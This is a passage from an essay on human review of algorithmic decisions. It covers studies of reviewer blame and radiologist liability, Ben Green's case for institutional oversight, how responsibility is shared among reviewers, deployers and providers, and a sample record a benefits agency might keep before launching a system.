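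Nobody in the experiment could have prevented the final crash, but people with several buttons still felt more responsible than people with one. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-options because a deployer could add them to make reviewers accept blame for outcomes they can't change.

Under the opposite design, an officer whose screen offers only "approve" may think of the errors as the system's and read less closely. The experiment suggests this but doesn't test it, because it measured how people felt after a crash and not how carefully they had looked. Its participants were also novices with nothing at stake. They rarely used the option to reject every action (under 2 per cent of decisions), probably because rejecting would not have saved the drone. A benefits officer is more likely to use a reject button if it sends the claim to a colleague who will decide it properly.

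### What jurors would teach a radiologist

Reviewers also respond to the blame they expect from others. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
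|---|---|
| Nothing (the case involved no AI) | just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case, but jurors punished it most when the AI had been right. They were more forgiving once they knew how often the AI was wrong.

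A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to agree with the AI's warnings even when she thought them mistaken. Suppose she doubts 100 warnings and is right about 95 of them. If she overrides them all, she misses five bleeds and faces jurors who are likely to find against her. If she accepts them all, she catches all five, but 95 patients have follow-up tests they didn't need. Accepting them may sometimes be the better medical choice, but her legal exposure pushes her towards it whether or not it is better for her patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

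That article reports a follow-up experiment from March 2026 with 282 mock jurors. They considered the same kind of case, in which the AI had flagged a scan and the radiologist had wrongly cleared it. When she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care. The figure was 53 per cent when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, although the patient suffered the same harm in both versions.

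Hospitals could respond by requiring two readings. That would take more time, and the dermatology and heart-sound experiments gave mixed evidence on whether judging first improves accuracy, so the requirement could protect the reviewer more than the patient.

Blame also depends on whether the reviewer departed from normal practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a case in which a cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The design repeats an American study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

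All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting seemed about equally reasonable. Two of the groups also thought it more reasonable to give the non-standard dose on the AI's advice than against it, though the treatment and the harm were the same. On a seven-point scale, Americans gave the doctor who followed the advice an average of 5.16 and the one who went against it 4.74. German physicians, whose colleagues act as court experts in such cases, made a similar distinction, but other Germans did not.

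The experiments used written scenarios, without the lawyers, expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial, and none observed how doctors change their behaviour. Albright's study of bail judges, described earlier, comes closer to showing such a change, since judges became more lenient when a recommendation could shield them from blame. If reviewers generally react this way, blaming them more for errors would partly defeat its purpose, because it would give them a reason to read the file but also to accept the machine's output whenever they were unsure.

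### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a government agency should have to prove its reviewers can do the job before it relies on them. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight gave policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool in the United States. Canada's rules, for example, require a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is close to what a human checkpoint provides.

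He claims that the policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. This leads to the second flaw. If a reviewer can't catch the errors, her presence still makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to her.

Green proposes institutional oversight in place of relying on human reviewers. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any human review works. It would then have to publish the justification and win approval through a public, democratic process before using the system. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

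Some reviewers do catch errors, including the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and the best tenth of the bail judges. These results count against any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't justify a policy that assumes everyone can. They also fit Green's remedy quite well. Allegheny County could have tested its workers with deliberately wrong scores and published the results. The bail court would have failed on its judges' average performance, but it might have passed if it had let only judges with good records override the algorithm. It would have had to check those judges on new cases, because some may just have been lucky.

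The demand for evidence could also keep out systems that would help. Suppose officers working alone decide 10 per cent of claims wrongly, the drafting tool gets 5 per cent wrong, and review neither adds nor removes errors. Refusing the tool because its reviewers add nothing would then mean 1,000 wrong decisions in 10,000 claims instead of 500. The agency would do better to publish those figures and seek approval for an openly automated system. Green would still ask whether a rigid rule suits decisions that depend on personal circumstances, which can't be settled by accuracy alone.

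A second reply is that without reviewers, a claimant may have nobody to hear an objection. Green doesn't propose this. He rejects both leaving decisions to algorithms and banning algorithms. But the worry is a good reason to separate routine review from appeals, which policies often combine. An officer who signs every draft has little to guide her search for rare errors, while one who hears objections can learn from the claimant what is missing from the file. The earlier calculation also showed that even an officer who does harm in routine review can do some good on appeals. An agency could therefore drop ineffective routine review and move its officers to appeals, though it would still need audits to find errors in decisions that nobody contested.

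### The reviewer, the deployer and the provider

The case for holding the reviewer responsible starts with her being the last person who can stop this refusal and the only one who has this claimant's file open. If she expects to answer for the refusal, she has a reason to read the file. Professions depend on this principle. A lawyer can't blame her search engine for a false citation, and US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes traditional medical law as placing liability squarely on clinicians. A licensed professional can also refuse to sign work that she isn't competent to judge.

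The argument for blaming the officer is convincing when she could have done the check and neglected it. It is much weaker when she had only four minutes or never learned the relevant rule. She may be unable to refuse without losing her job, and threatening her with blame can't teach her a rule she doesn't know.

The deployer controls more of what determines the result than the reviewer does. It chose the tool, selected the reviewers and set their workload, and it keeps the savings. Suppose an agency cuts review from 15 minutes to four on 10,000 drafts, 500 of which are wrong. It saves about 1,830 hours, or roughly $73,000 at $40 an hour. If the shorter reviews lower the detection rate from 80 to 20 per cent, another 300 errors get through. At $5,000 for each wrongful refusal, the figure used earlier, claimants lose $1.5 million. The cut saves the agency money only because it doesn't pay for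 those losses. If it had to, it would have a strong reason to keep the longer reviews, a choice the officer working under the quota doesn't have.

A deployer can fairly object that it doesn't know everything about the tool. Many agencies can't inspect the model, and the provider may change it without much warning. The provider also sees failures that no single customer could recognise. If a fault affects one draft in 5,000, an agency with 10,000 drafts a year will encounter it about twice and may well miss it both times. A provider with 40 such customers will have around 80 examples if they report them, and one repair protects every customer. Airbus was in this position with its sensors. If a provider knows about a fault and doesn't disclose it, neither the deployer nor the reviewer can guard against it.

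But a provider can't set an agency's quotas or choose its staff. It may have sold a general-purpose model without knowing that anyone would use it to refuse benefits, and the agency may have rewritten the model's instructions. Making the provider pay for every error would hold it responsible for decisions that others made.

Sharing responsibility is attractive because each party controls something different. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of European radiologists in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The French appeal court divided responsibility for Flight 447 between the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline, and assigned none to the crew.

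Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody accountable. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a failure and each can blame the others. A claimant who has lost her income should not have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the quota before anyone helps her.

The deployer is the best party to answer first to the person affected, because it made the decision and can correct it whoever caused the error. It could then recover some of the cost from a provider that hid or failed to fix a known fault. The reviewer would answer to their employer for what they neglected, judged against colleagues with the same training, time and information. This arrangement would put the first cost on the organisation that can change the most. Deployers would still argue with providers over what each knew, and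 a small council would have less power than a large bank to negotiate terms for recovering costs.

### What to record before launch

None of this works unless someone can reconstruct who decided what. A record written before launch is more reliable than the first explanations in the case reports, because the people writing it don't yet know which error they will have to defend.

Here is what the benefits agency might write, using the careful officer's figures from the theory section.

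| What to record | Example entry | What it helps establish after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Who can judge the output | Named officers who have passed a test on benefits law, and the types of claim each may review | Whether the file went to someone able to assess it |
| Detection rate | 80% of 400 planted errors caught and 2% of correct drafts overturned, with the tool's version and the test date | Whether the agency knew how much its reviewers missed |
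| Time per case | 15 minutes, or 2,500 hours for 10,000 drafts | Whether the officer had the time that the test assumed |
| Power to stop | Any officer can reject a draft, and the head of appeals can suspend the tool the same day | Who could have acted on a warning, and whether they did |
| Owner of the residual risk | The benefits director accepts about 290 wrong decisions in every 10,000 and holds a budget for putting them right | Who chose to go ahead, and who pays |

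Residual risk is the harm that remains when the checkpoint works as planned. At the costs used earlier ($5,000 for each of the 100 missed errors and $1,000 for each of the 190 spoiled drafts), it comes to $690,000. A director who has to sign for that amount may ask for better evidence or decide not to launch. If no one will sign, the agency learns that it was relying on its officers to carry a risk its managers would not accept.

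The agency also needs a record of each case. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends keeping the evidence a system used, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the rule that authorised each action. It also recommends that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. The paper argues from existing research and does not test these measures. An officer with a quota could easily paste the same sentence into every file, but times and document logs are harder to fake.

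The entries in the launch record have to be updated when the system changes. A new version of the tool may make different errors, so the old detection rate no longer applies, and a higher quota undermines the test that justified the launch. Each change needs a date and the name of the person who approved it. If the launch record allows 15 minutes for a file but the officer had four, according to the log, the manager who shortened the reviews has to explain that decision before anyone asks the officer why she missed the letter on page 61.
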